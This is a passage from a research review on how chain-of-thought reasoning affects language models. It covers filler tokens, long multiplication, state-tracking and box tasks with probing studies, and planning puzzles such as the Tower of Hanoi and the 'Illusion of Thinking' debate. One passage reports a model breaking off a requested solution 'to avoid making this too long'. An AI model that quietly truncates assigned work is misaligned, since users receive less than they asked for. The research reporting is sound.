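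The researchers then translated the network's internal state at the filler positions into the tokens it most resembled. In 82 per cent of cases, the middle value (81 in the example) was among the two strongest numbers. Copying the internal state from one problem's filler into another's changed the answer about a third of the time, so the model was using what it stored there.

With filler, earlier values showed up in lower layers and later values in higher layers, as they do when the model answers in a single pass. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler seems to spread the single-pass calculation over more positions, which would explain why it helps much less than writing out the steps. Brauer and colleagues note that they made this comparison by eye, on a single task.

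But filler does not always work this way. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler. With ten examples in the prompt, counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent but had no effect on Qwen3-235B's. In one test with no examples, filler did help Qwen3-235B, and the gain persisted even when the researchers blocked the filler from drawing on anything before it, including the question, so computation about the question can't explain it. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

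Researchers also disagree about which models benefit. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested filler on general-knowledge and science questions and found gains of up to 12.4 points, with larger gains in smaller models. Greenblatt found nearly the opposite on maths, where the weakest models gained little or nothing.

### Long multiplication in a single pass

Direct answers have improved most visibly in long multiplication. A digit of the product can depend on many pairs of digits, and the carries can be much larger than one and run across several columns. GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 90B could not reliably multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps, even after fine-tuning on the task.

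*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared a small network trained only on questions and answers with one that first trained with written steps, which the researchers gradually removed. The second network could eventually multiply without writing any steps. Its attention had formed a branching structure that selects the right pairs of digits and stores their products for later columns, which the first network never developed. Changing the training to push a network towards these long-range connections also produced perfect accuracy, without any written steps. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), small networks trained from scratch learned to carry in a single pass with the help of separators, so the obstacle in this case was learning to carry, not a lack of depth.

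The introduction to that paper describes multi-digit multiplication as still unreliable even for leading models. For some of them that is out of date. Baherwani and colleagues had 13 models answer at once, with ten solved examples in the prompt, on four-digit multiplication and on expressions with five to seven nested operations. These are some of the scores without filler:

| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
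|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |

The researchers could not start the answer for the two GPT models, so those figures may be less reliable. The other results show that a model can be nearly perfect at multiplication and still fail most problems in which one result feeds into the next, with Qwen3.5 the clearest example. GPT-5.5 handled both the multiplication and the multi-step problems.

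Written steps don't make a model able to multiply if one of the steps is too big. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer network learned to split 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and work out each product separately. It got the single-digit products and the zeros right, but the format then required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step, and it scored 0 per cent on the multiplication problems. The same network could add two numbers almost perfectly, so writing a running total after each addition might well have fixed the problem.

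### Which kinds of task benefit

Most of the experiments so far involve calculation. Sprague and colleagues asked whether the gains extend to other tasks. They went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers. They sorted the 1,218 comparisons in those papers by type of task.

With a chain of thought, scores on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding a path through a network, rose by 14.2 points on average. Mathematics gained 12.3 points and logical reasoning 6.9. The combined score for these three groups rose from 45.5 to 56.9 per cent, while the score for all other tasks rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues did not count the smaller gain as a success, because a chain of thought also uses more computation. Several of the other tasks that did improve turned out to involve calculation, including a spatial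 puzzle that mostly requires counting steps.

Published results may be skewed towards cases where a method works, so the researchers also tested 14 models themselves on 20 sets of questions. The largest gain on GSM8K was 66.9 points. There was little or no gain on questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension.

A chain of thought raises the overall score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response, and up to 95 per cent of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either place. This test is rough because it relies partly on what the model wrote, but it needs no judgement about which questions count as mathematics.

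They also looked at which part of the work the steps help with. For maths problems, the model first wrote a plan as a short Python program, then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it step by step. Most of the gain came from working through the calculation, and little came from having a plan. This fits the proofs, in which written steps help because each one can use the result of the one before. Running the program on a computer did better still, as a later section describes.

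Sprague and colleagues tested models that mostly wrote steps because they were prompted to, so their results don't settle how much training to reason at length can help models on common-sense questions.

### When steps lower accuracy

Written steps lower accuracy on some tasks, and did so even in early experiments. On a set of common-sense questions, the largest GPT-3 model that Wei and colleagues tested scored 79.5 per cent when answering directly and 73.5 per cent with a chain of thought.

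*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested MedGemma, a Google model trained on medical text, on 4,183 medical questions. Asking for steps turned 512 wrong answers into right ones and 750 right answers into wrong ones, a net loss of 5.7 percentage points in accuracy. In one case about organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly named the condition and the antidote, atropine, but then went on to choose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse. The researchers suggest that medical training had already given the model good immediate answers and that the steps overrode them. The counts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

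The effect also appears in reasoning models that let users turn the trace off. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests simple operations on letters, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with thinking off and 0.819 with it on, while Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way. Qwen was already near the top of the scale without a trace, so adding one could do little except introduce mistakes.

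The effect of extra thinking can depend on the type of question, even within one test such as *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense trick questions. Extra thinking helped when the right answer depended on what someone meant rather than what they literally said, because the model had a chance to revise its first reading. On some questions about everyday physics or the scope of a word, the model's first answer was right and further reasoning led it to a wrong one.

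### Models that write steps without being asked

Reasoning models have changed what these experiments can compare, because they write out their reasoning whatever the prompt. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that keep reasoning after being told to answer directly or being given the correct answer. Because such models already think step by step without being told to, the informative experiment now compares the same model with its thinking switched on, switched off or cut short.

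*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) locates the benefit within a response by estimating, after each step, how likely the model is to finish with the right answer. Turning on thinking raised the share of responses that had a high chance of success at the first step from 24 to 61 per cent, but it did not produce many more responses that began badly and recovered. The paper takes this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. However, a model that reliably works its way to the answer in writing would also have a high chance at the first step, so the result doesn't show that the writing is unnecessary.

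According to the survey, accuracy often first rises and then falls as traces get longer, and reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times more than ordinary models on trivial problems, for almost no gain.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) checks what answer a model would give at each point in a reasoning trace. Many traces reached the right answer and then changed to a wrong one. About 100 steps after a trace was first right, the chance that it was still right had fallen to around 20 per cent. If Qwen3 had always stopped at the best moment, it would have scored 91.7 per cent instead of 58.3 on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, and 77.9 per cent instead of 55.8 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

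Those figures are upper limits, because nobody can stop a model at the best moment without knowing the answer. GPQA is also multiple choice with four options, so a model that keeps changing its answer will eventually reach the right one by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so chance explains much less of the gap there.

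## Experiments on tracking a changing state

When a model gets a word problem wrong, it may have misread the question, chosen the wrong calculation or made an arithmetic error. Tests of state tracking remove these difficulties. They describe a small world in plain sentences, list some changes to it, and ask about its final state. Each change is simple, the model doesn't need to plan, and the text contains everything needed to answer.

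### The box task

In the best-known test of this kind, objects go into boxes, come out or move from one box to another. Here is a small version with six changes.

| Change | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | book | apple, bell | coat |
| 1. Move the book from Box 1 to Box 2 | nothing | apple, bell, book | coat |
| 2. Remove the apple from Box 2 | nothing | bell, book | coat |
| 3. Put the key into Box 1 | key | bell, book | coat |
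| 4. Move the bell from Box 2 to Box 3 | key | book | coat, bell |
| 5. Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2 | nothing | book, key | coat, bell |
| 6. Remove the coat from Box 3 | nothing | book, key | bell |

The model sees only the starting contents and the six sentences, and has to complete "Box 2 contains the". The right answer is the book and the key. Wrong answers can show where the state was lost:

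- "Apple and bell" are the starting contents, so none of the changes had any effect on the answer.
- "Apple, bell, book and key" lists everything that was ever in the box. The additions counted but the removals did not.
- "Bell, book and key" is right except for one missed move, the fourth.
- "Book" was the right answer after four changes, so the fifth is missing.

A model could answer correctly without working out what was in the other boxes. Four of the six sentences mention Box 2, and each names the object that moves. Once it reaches the question, the model could pick out those four sentences and cross off the objects that left.

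Kim and Schuster (2023) designed the task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* after finding a flaw in earlier evidence. Other researchers had described beakers of coloured liquid to a network and reported that they could read the correct state of about three-quarters of the beakers from its internal values. But 62.7 per cent of those states had not changed from the start, and in many other cases an instruction to drain the beaker revealed the answer. On the remaining eighth, accuracy was 3.1 per cent.

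Kim and Schuster therefore chose objects at random and left out any instruction that empties a box regardless of its contents. Each scenario had seven boxes, with up to three objects in each, and twelve changes. The model earned credit only for naming a box's exact contents, and they reported accuracy by how many times the box had changed.

Most of the models they tested in 2023 failed. GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a smaller Google model, mostly repeated the boxes' starting contents. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that picked at random from the objects mentioned alongside the box, and it was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to the same box. It did worse when the instructions said to move "the contents" of a box without naming them, so that a model couldn't answer just by picking out the relevant sentences. With several changes of this kind, its accuracy quickly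 fell towards the baseline.

Kim and Schuster suspected that the GPT-3.5 models had benefited from training on large amounts of computer code, which requires keeping track of the values of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this by comparing open models with versions trained further on code. The code-trained versions generally did better, especially the larger ones. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama, got 64.9 per cent right on boxes that had changed at least once. The researchers reported unchanged boxes separately because a model can do well on them and still fail on the others. The original Llama 7B scored 98 per cent on unchanged boxes and 4 per cent on the rest.

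### Accuracy as changes accumulate

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) measured how accuracy varies as the number of changes a model must track rises from zero to ten. It used three tasks. In LinearWorld, people standing in a line swap positions. In HandSwap, one person holds an apple, another a banana and a third nothing, and they swap what they hold. In Lights, switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. With no changes, nearly every model answered nearly every question correctly, so the models could understand the descriptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HandSwap, where guessing gets about a third right.

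| Model | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 84 | 47 | 35 | 36 |
| Mixtral | 66 | 49 | 37 | 42 |
| Mixtral, chain of thought | 78 | 53 | 43 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 58 | 32 | 24 |
| Llama 3 70B, chain of thought | 100 | 72 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
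| Ignoring every swap | 35 | 40 | 40 | 34 |

Each figure comes from about 50 sequences, so differences of a few points mean little. The older models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, scored close to chance after two or three swaps, and a chain of thought helped them only on the first swap or so. Llama 3 70B scored at chance without a chain of thought and answered mostly correctly with one.

GPT-4o wrote out a chain of thought even when it was not asked for one. Rezaee and colleagues found that its replies grew longer as the number of changes rose, almost as regularly when they had not asked for reasoning (a correlation of 0.85) as when they had (0.91). So although GPT-4o seems not to need a chain of thought, its row without chain-of-thought prompting does not show how well it can answer directly.

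The older models gained more from written steps on Lights. After ten presses, a chain of thought raised Mixtral's score from 41 to 78 per cent, but it made almost no difference on the other two tasks. Lights may be easier because each switch sets certain lights on or off regardless of their current state, so only the last press that affects a room determines whether its light is on.

In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) limited replies to 16 tokens and asked for a single number, so that models could not write out steps unasked. In their test, three people start with some points, then gain, lose or give each other points, and the model has to say how many one of them has. The 18 models averaged 84.9 per cent on a single sum and 31.7 per cent on lists of three to seven changes. When asked to write out steps for the same lists, with 512 tokens allowed, they averaged 88.0 per cent, and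 twelve got all 60 questions right.

Even GPT-5.2, the strongest model, did poorly on longer lists when it had to answer directly. It got 56 of the 60 shorter lists right, but only 21 of the 140 lists with 10 to 100 changes. From 50 changes onwards, no model got more than 2 out of 20 right.

Some of the low scores come from the 16-token limit on replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 60 shorter lists right under that limit and all of them right with written steps. On the longer lists, every one of its replies was cut off. Unlike in the swapping puzzles, the order of the changes does not affect the answer, so a model only needs to add up one person's gains and losses. The strict format therefore tests mental addition as much as state tracking.

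### Stories, and a comparison with people

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used short stories instead of seven numbered boxes to test both language models and 48 people. In one story, Anna is tidying her room. She puts a postcard in a box, moves a scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the box. The reader then has to say where the postcard is. The stories had five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

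People answered questions on the first four levels. When they typed the location, their accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent on the simplest stories to 65.0 per cent on the fourth level. When they chose between two options, it fell from 89.0 to 76.0 per cent. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the number of things to keep track of seems to matter more than the length of the story.

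To give the models the two-option test, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, one in which the character later takes the object from the right place and one in which she takes it from a wrong place. Accuracy in Pythia, a family of open models, rose from 53.5 per cent at 70 million parameters, close to guessing, to 89.6 per cent at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron estimate that the models match people at 410 million parameters. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect at every level.

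Kim and colleagues had found good tracking on the box task only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and a great deal of code training. The stories require less of a model, because it only has to give the location of one object, whereas in the box task it has to list everything inside a box. In the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, finding the last sentence that mentions the object's move is enough, since that sentence also names the place where the object ends up. For Box 2 in the example above, a model has to combine four sentences and leave out two objects.

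The models were not relying on where things usually are, since their scores stayed within three points when the researchers replaced keys and books with made-up words or with unlikely objects such as a volcano. The study leaves open whether training on code matters, because both model families had seen some code.

The comparison with people is also limited because participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to read the question and answer, while a model can refer back to every word as it answers. Kim and Schuster had raised this point about their own task. They expected that people could not keep track of seven boxes in their heads, but the two researchers had no trouble when they could reread the text.

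### Inside a model that answers at once

A model that gives the right answer may have updated a record of the boxes as it read, or it may have collected the relevant information only after reaching the question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined models' internal computations to find out which. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and repeated many of the tests on Llama 3.1 70B. The models had to complete the sentence about the box immediately.

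Tang and colleagues mainly used probes, small classifiers trained to read one particular fact from a network's internal values. If a probe can read a fact reliably, the network holds that information in some form at that point. They applied probes at the last word before the answer, "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes was trained to identify which box each object was in, and another only whether each object was in the box being asked about. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30 per cent of the time and the second nearly 90 per cent. The network had information about the box being asked about but no usable record of the others. Probes on the earlier sentences did not find updated contents there either.

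Tang and colleagues found that the network gathers the relevant sentences in parallel at the last token, once the text has shown which box matters. If the network applied the changes in order from layer to layer, the older contents of the box should be readable in lower layers and the final contents in higher ones, but they found no such order.

They then asked how a network handles removal, when it must leave an object out of its answer. Adding a sentence that removed an object lowered that object's score relative to the others, even when the sentence concerned a different box. Probes found a signal marking the removal, which the paper calls a remove tag, at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing the tag at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The tag the network uses therefore marks an object as removed from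 every box.

The original box task could not reveal this, because each object appears only once, and an object taken out of its box is no longer anywhere in the task. Tang and colleagues predicted that models would fail in three situations the task did not include, and tested each on 300 cases. The last two columns show how often models wrongly left the object out of their answer.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
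|---|---|---|---|
| The removal names the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object goes back in | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in a single layer brought the object back in many of the failed cases. In the first situation, this worked in 66 per cent of the smaller model's failures and 59 per cent of the larger model's. In the second, it worked in 73 and 74 per cent respectively. These figures are for whichever layer worked best. When an object went back in, the repair worked in only 24 per cent of the smaller model's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two events right. The larger model hardly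 ever failed there, so its result is based on only a handful of cases.

Networks trained on the task can be more systematic. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models on the cup puzzle to predict the correct order after every move. They used probes, which show only that information is present in the network, and activation patching, which shows whether the network uses it. Patching, which Brauer and colleagues applied to filler tokens, copies internal values from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Here the two inputs differed in one move.

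The trained models used the pairwise merging that theorists had described for this puzzle, with each layer covering about twice as many moves as the one below. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. Accuracy was nearly perfect on lists up to about the length of those used in training, and dropped steeply on longer ones.

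Neither study found a network that updated the state one change at a time. The trained models merged moves, while Tang and colleagues' models gathered sentences. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the box sentences name the objects, so a model can copy names instead of working out what each change did.

### What a written trace changes

A model that writes the contents after every change, as in the rows of the table of boxes, has to produce the intermediate states that the probes could not find. Each row then depends only on the previous row and one new sentence. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in small transformers that were trained on 60-state puzzles, including the cups, and that wrote the state after every move.

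Patching showed that the model's output at each step depended mostly on two places in the text, the next move and the state the model had just written. In the last few layers, different groups of neurons responded to different resulting states, and the researchers could identify the state from these groups almost perfectly. The same parts of the network had the same function at every step. Zhang and colleagues also split the moves into groups, trained the networks on lists that each used only one group, and tested them on lists that mixed all the groups. The transformers that wrote their steps still got everything right, which suggests that they were using the states they had written and not a shortcut based on the list of moves.

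These studies suggest that a trace makes a model keep a running record that it does not keep unaided. The evidence comes from different networks, though, and Zhang and colleagues' models had trained on correct traces. Tang and colleagues offer another explanation, which they did not test, for why written steps help on the box task. The part of the removal signal that encodes which box an object left fades as more sentences follow, and a trace keeps each stretch of text short.

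A correct record may not be enough by itself. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave models a small file system with some locked files. The models had to archive the unlocked log files and leave the locked ones alone. Occasionally a background job locked or unlocked one file and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. Without reasoning, 22.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When the model reasoned before each command, between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent did.

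The researchers then stopped the model at 400 saved points and varied what came just before the next command. With nothing added, 49 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts broke the rule, and adding a row of dots as long as its usual reasoning made almost no difference. The figure fell to 6 per cent with the model's own reasoning, but only to 32 per cent with an accurate table of every file's lock and location. The model often moved a file that the table listed as locked.

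This is partly because many of these errors were not tracking errors. Without reasoning, 106 of the 112 wrong moves of log files involved files that were last stated to be "locked" and whose lock had not changed since. Reasoning seems to help the model apply the rule as well as work out the state. When a lock had switched since the model last saw its value, Qwen3-8B's direct answers leaned towards the old value, and reasoning largely corrected this.

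Outdated notes can lead to errors. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly written that a file was unlocked before the job locked it. Without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases when the note was still in its context and in 10 when it was not. With the note and fresh reasoning, it did so in 21 cases. In all 21, the job had also switched that file's lock earlier, so the model may have confused the new announcement with an old one. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence cut these moves from 26 to 13, which fits that explanation but does not prove it.

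### Large reasoning models

None of the studies of networks' insides examined a large reasoning model while it was writing its trace. Tang and colleagues' models answered immediately, and the larger one failed less often than the smaller in all three situations, so removal failures may be rarer still in bigger models. Mouseli and Moayedi tested reasoning models, but only small ones, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. When they gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a slightly different history, it followed that reasoning almost regardless of the real history. This shows that the trace affects what the model does, but not how the model reached its conclusions in the first place.

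A large model's trace may also leave out the intermediate states. In a version of LinearWorld where people move a given number of places instead of swapping, Rezaee and colleagues saw models collect all of one person's moves and add them up in a single line, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. This shortcut is legitimate, but it is a written version of the strategy Tang and colleagues found inside networks, which is to gather the information at the end.

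Short lists no longer separate strong models that can write out their steps, because the task is too easy. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) gave models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash inputs of 512,000 tokens, with reasoning on and an instruction not to rely on code. The tasks included following balls under swapped cups, counting coins in piles, and keeping a list of buy and sell orders up to date. On these three, the models often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing, although they were nearly perfect at finding facts in texts of that length.

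The test also limited reasoning models to about 16,000 extra tokens for their traces. An input of the length tested probably contains tens of thousands of changes, so the models could not write down the state after each one. Yen and colleagues found that reasoning models often ran out of tokens or oversimplified the problem. Their scores reflect performance when the trace is much shorter than the list of changes. The test did not measure how far the same models could get with room to record every step.

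## Puzzles and planning tasks of increasing size

A planning task gives the model a starting state, a goal and a set of allowed actions, and the model has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. This requires state tracking, because an action that the rules allow now may be impossible two steps later. But the model also has to choose the actions itself, whereas a state-tracking test lists the changes in the text. Choosing them requires search, because many allowed actions bring the model no closer to the goal.

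### Setting and checking a planning task

The usual example is Blocksworld, in which blocks stand on a table or on one another, and only a block with nothing on top of it can be moved. Suppose A, B and C all start on the table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C and then A on B works. If A goes on B first, half the goal is met, but A must come off before B can go on C.

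Planning researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the facts that can be true, such as "block A is on the table", and the actions, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. A task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes a delivery domain in which the action "drive" moves a truck between two connected cities.

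A plan checker goes through a proposed plan one action at a time, testing whether each action's conditions hold at that point and whether the final state meets the goal. Researchers commonly use a checker called VAL. A plan can pass even if it is roundabout, but a single impossible action makes it fail.

A classical planner is a program that reads the same two files and searches for a plan without a language model. Researchers have held competitions between such programs since 1998. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires a shortest one and is much harder. The experiments here test language models without a planner, and the next section describes how a model can pass a task to one.

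### What a larger puzzle reveals

A single score combines results on easy and hard problems, so two models can both score 50% even if one solves half the puzzles at every size and the other solves all the small ones and none of the large ones. Researchers can distinguish these cases by increasing the puzzle size while keeping the rules the same. Puzzles of any size are also easy to generate, so they can use new ones that models are unlikely to have memorised.

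The Tower of Hanoi is a popular choice because the number of moves it requires grows so fast as disks are added. The puzzle has three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg, stacked from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player has to move the whole pile to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The last column of the table shows how often a solver would finish without a mistake if it had a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each move right, however many disks there were.

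| Disks | Fewest moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically zero |

A solver with a constant error rate per move could look reliable on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi and hopeless on a thirteen-disk one, although it works the same way on both. A steep fall in accuracy as puzzles grow is therefore weak evidence that a model can no longer apply the method. The position of the first mistake is more informative, because this solver would make it after about the same number of moves in a large puzzle as in a small one.

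Size is also only a rough guide to difficulty. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) compared several quick estimates with the length of the shortest plan in three domains. The number of objects had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with that length. An estimate that planners have used for decades, which assumes that no action undoes anything, reached 0.93.

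### Chain-of-thought prompts in Blocksworld

Much of the early evidence on planning came from PlanBench, a test that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, but the models of the time could not solve them reliably.

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether a chain of thought would help, and how closely the worked examples had to match the problem. Their main comparison used an especially easy kind of task, in which every block starts on the table and the model only has to build a single tower by finding the bottom block and adding the others in order. The examples showed towers of two or three blocks, and the 261 test problems required towers of three to 20.

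| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" added | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| An example that gives the state before and after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of building one tower from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

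Taking every tower apart and then building the ones in the goal solves any Blocksworld problem, and the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

Accuracy fell quickly as the towers grew taller than those in the examples, whatever the prompt. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were copying the pattern of the examples and had not learned a procedure. They also wrote that only the narrowest prompt kept close to the full gain. Their figures support this second claim less well, since the general method gave GPT-4 most of the gain and helped Claude 3 Opus more than the narrow one did. The large improvement came from showing a method for Blocksworld, whether general or narrow.

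Stechly and colleagues' other tests had mixed results. With the examples that Wei and colleagues had used for the coin puzzle, GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes on up to four flips, and its accuracy first dropped below 90 per cent at 31. On nested arithmetic with one-digit numbers, it failed as the expressions grew. To check whether small errors were adding up, the researchers tested all 118 one-digit sums that have a one-digit result, and every model got them all right. They took this to mean that the models had not learned the procedure. But working through a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying the rest correctly, which separate sums don't test.

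### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Reasoning models reopened the question, because they write long traces without needing examples. In June 2025 a team at Apple published the best-known sceptical study of them. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

- the Tower of Hanoi
- Blocksworld
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces in a row have to change places by sliding forward or jumping over a piece of the other colour
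- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared pairs of closely related models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

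On the smallest puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well as the thinking versions or better, and wrote less. Thinking helped considerably on medium-sized puzzles, but both versions scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter around the point where accuracy collapsed, although most were well below the token limit.

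Two further findings seemed more damaging than the collapse itself. Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. They also found that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. A solver with a constant error rate whose first mistake typically came there would finish a five-disk puzzle, which needs 31 moves, less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. The risk of a mistake on each move must therefore have grown with the puzzle. Claude got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

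The strangest result was in River Crossing, where the puzzle with three pairs of people takes 11 moves and Claude got about four right. The researchers suggest that larger versions are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training.

### The replies

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Its clearest point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The Apple team had kept the boat at three places while adding pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs, so the models scored zero on puzzles that no one could solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule. A boat with four or more places can get any number of pairs across, but a boat with three places can get at most five pairs across, and a boat with two places at most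 three pairs.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted this in a revised version of their paper and dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair case has a solution.

The other main objection was about length. Lawsen estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. An earlier draft had put the maximum at about seven disks, near the point of collapse, because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. The corrected maximum is well beyond the sizes where accuracy fell, so the token limit can't be the cause. Lawsen argued instead that models choose to stop, and quoted one that broke off a solution "to avoid making this too long". That would explain an incomplete list of moves better than one with an early mistake.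 When Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, the collapse remained.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen made only a few attempts, but nearly all were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models knew the method. It doesn't show whether they could carry out the steps reliably themselves, which they had failed to do in the original test, because here the program carries them out.

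A further objection was that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule determines every move, so a long solution mainly tests whether a model can keep applying it. Blocksworld can offer many choices at each step, and the Apple prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is very hard to find in large cases. The checker accepted any valid solution, but the models were not told this.

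### One move at a time

One way to settle the argument is to spare the model from writing out the long list of moves. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play the Tower of Hanoi through tool calls. The model named one move at a time, and the software carried it out or refused it and then returned the resulting position, so the model no longer had to keep track of the disks.

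Both models failed at smaller sizes when they played move by move than when they wrote the whole solution in one go. They kept looping back to earlier positions, often repeating the moves they had made from there, although the full history was in their context. Su and colleagues suggest that a model answering in one go can draw on solutions it has seen in training, while playing move by move leads it into positions those solutions never pass through. They ran each test only once and used only versions of the models that don't write a long reasoning trace, so the result doesn't show how a reasoning model would play.

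*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved a far larger puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without a mistake. The system called GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, separately for each move. Each call contained only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call.

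The system also repeated every step several times and took a vote. It kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong replies agree, the right answer wins a vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

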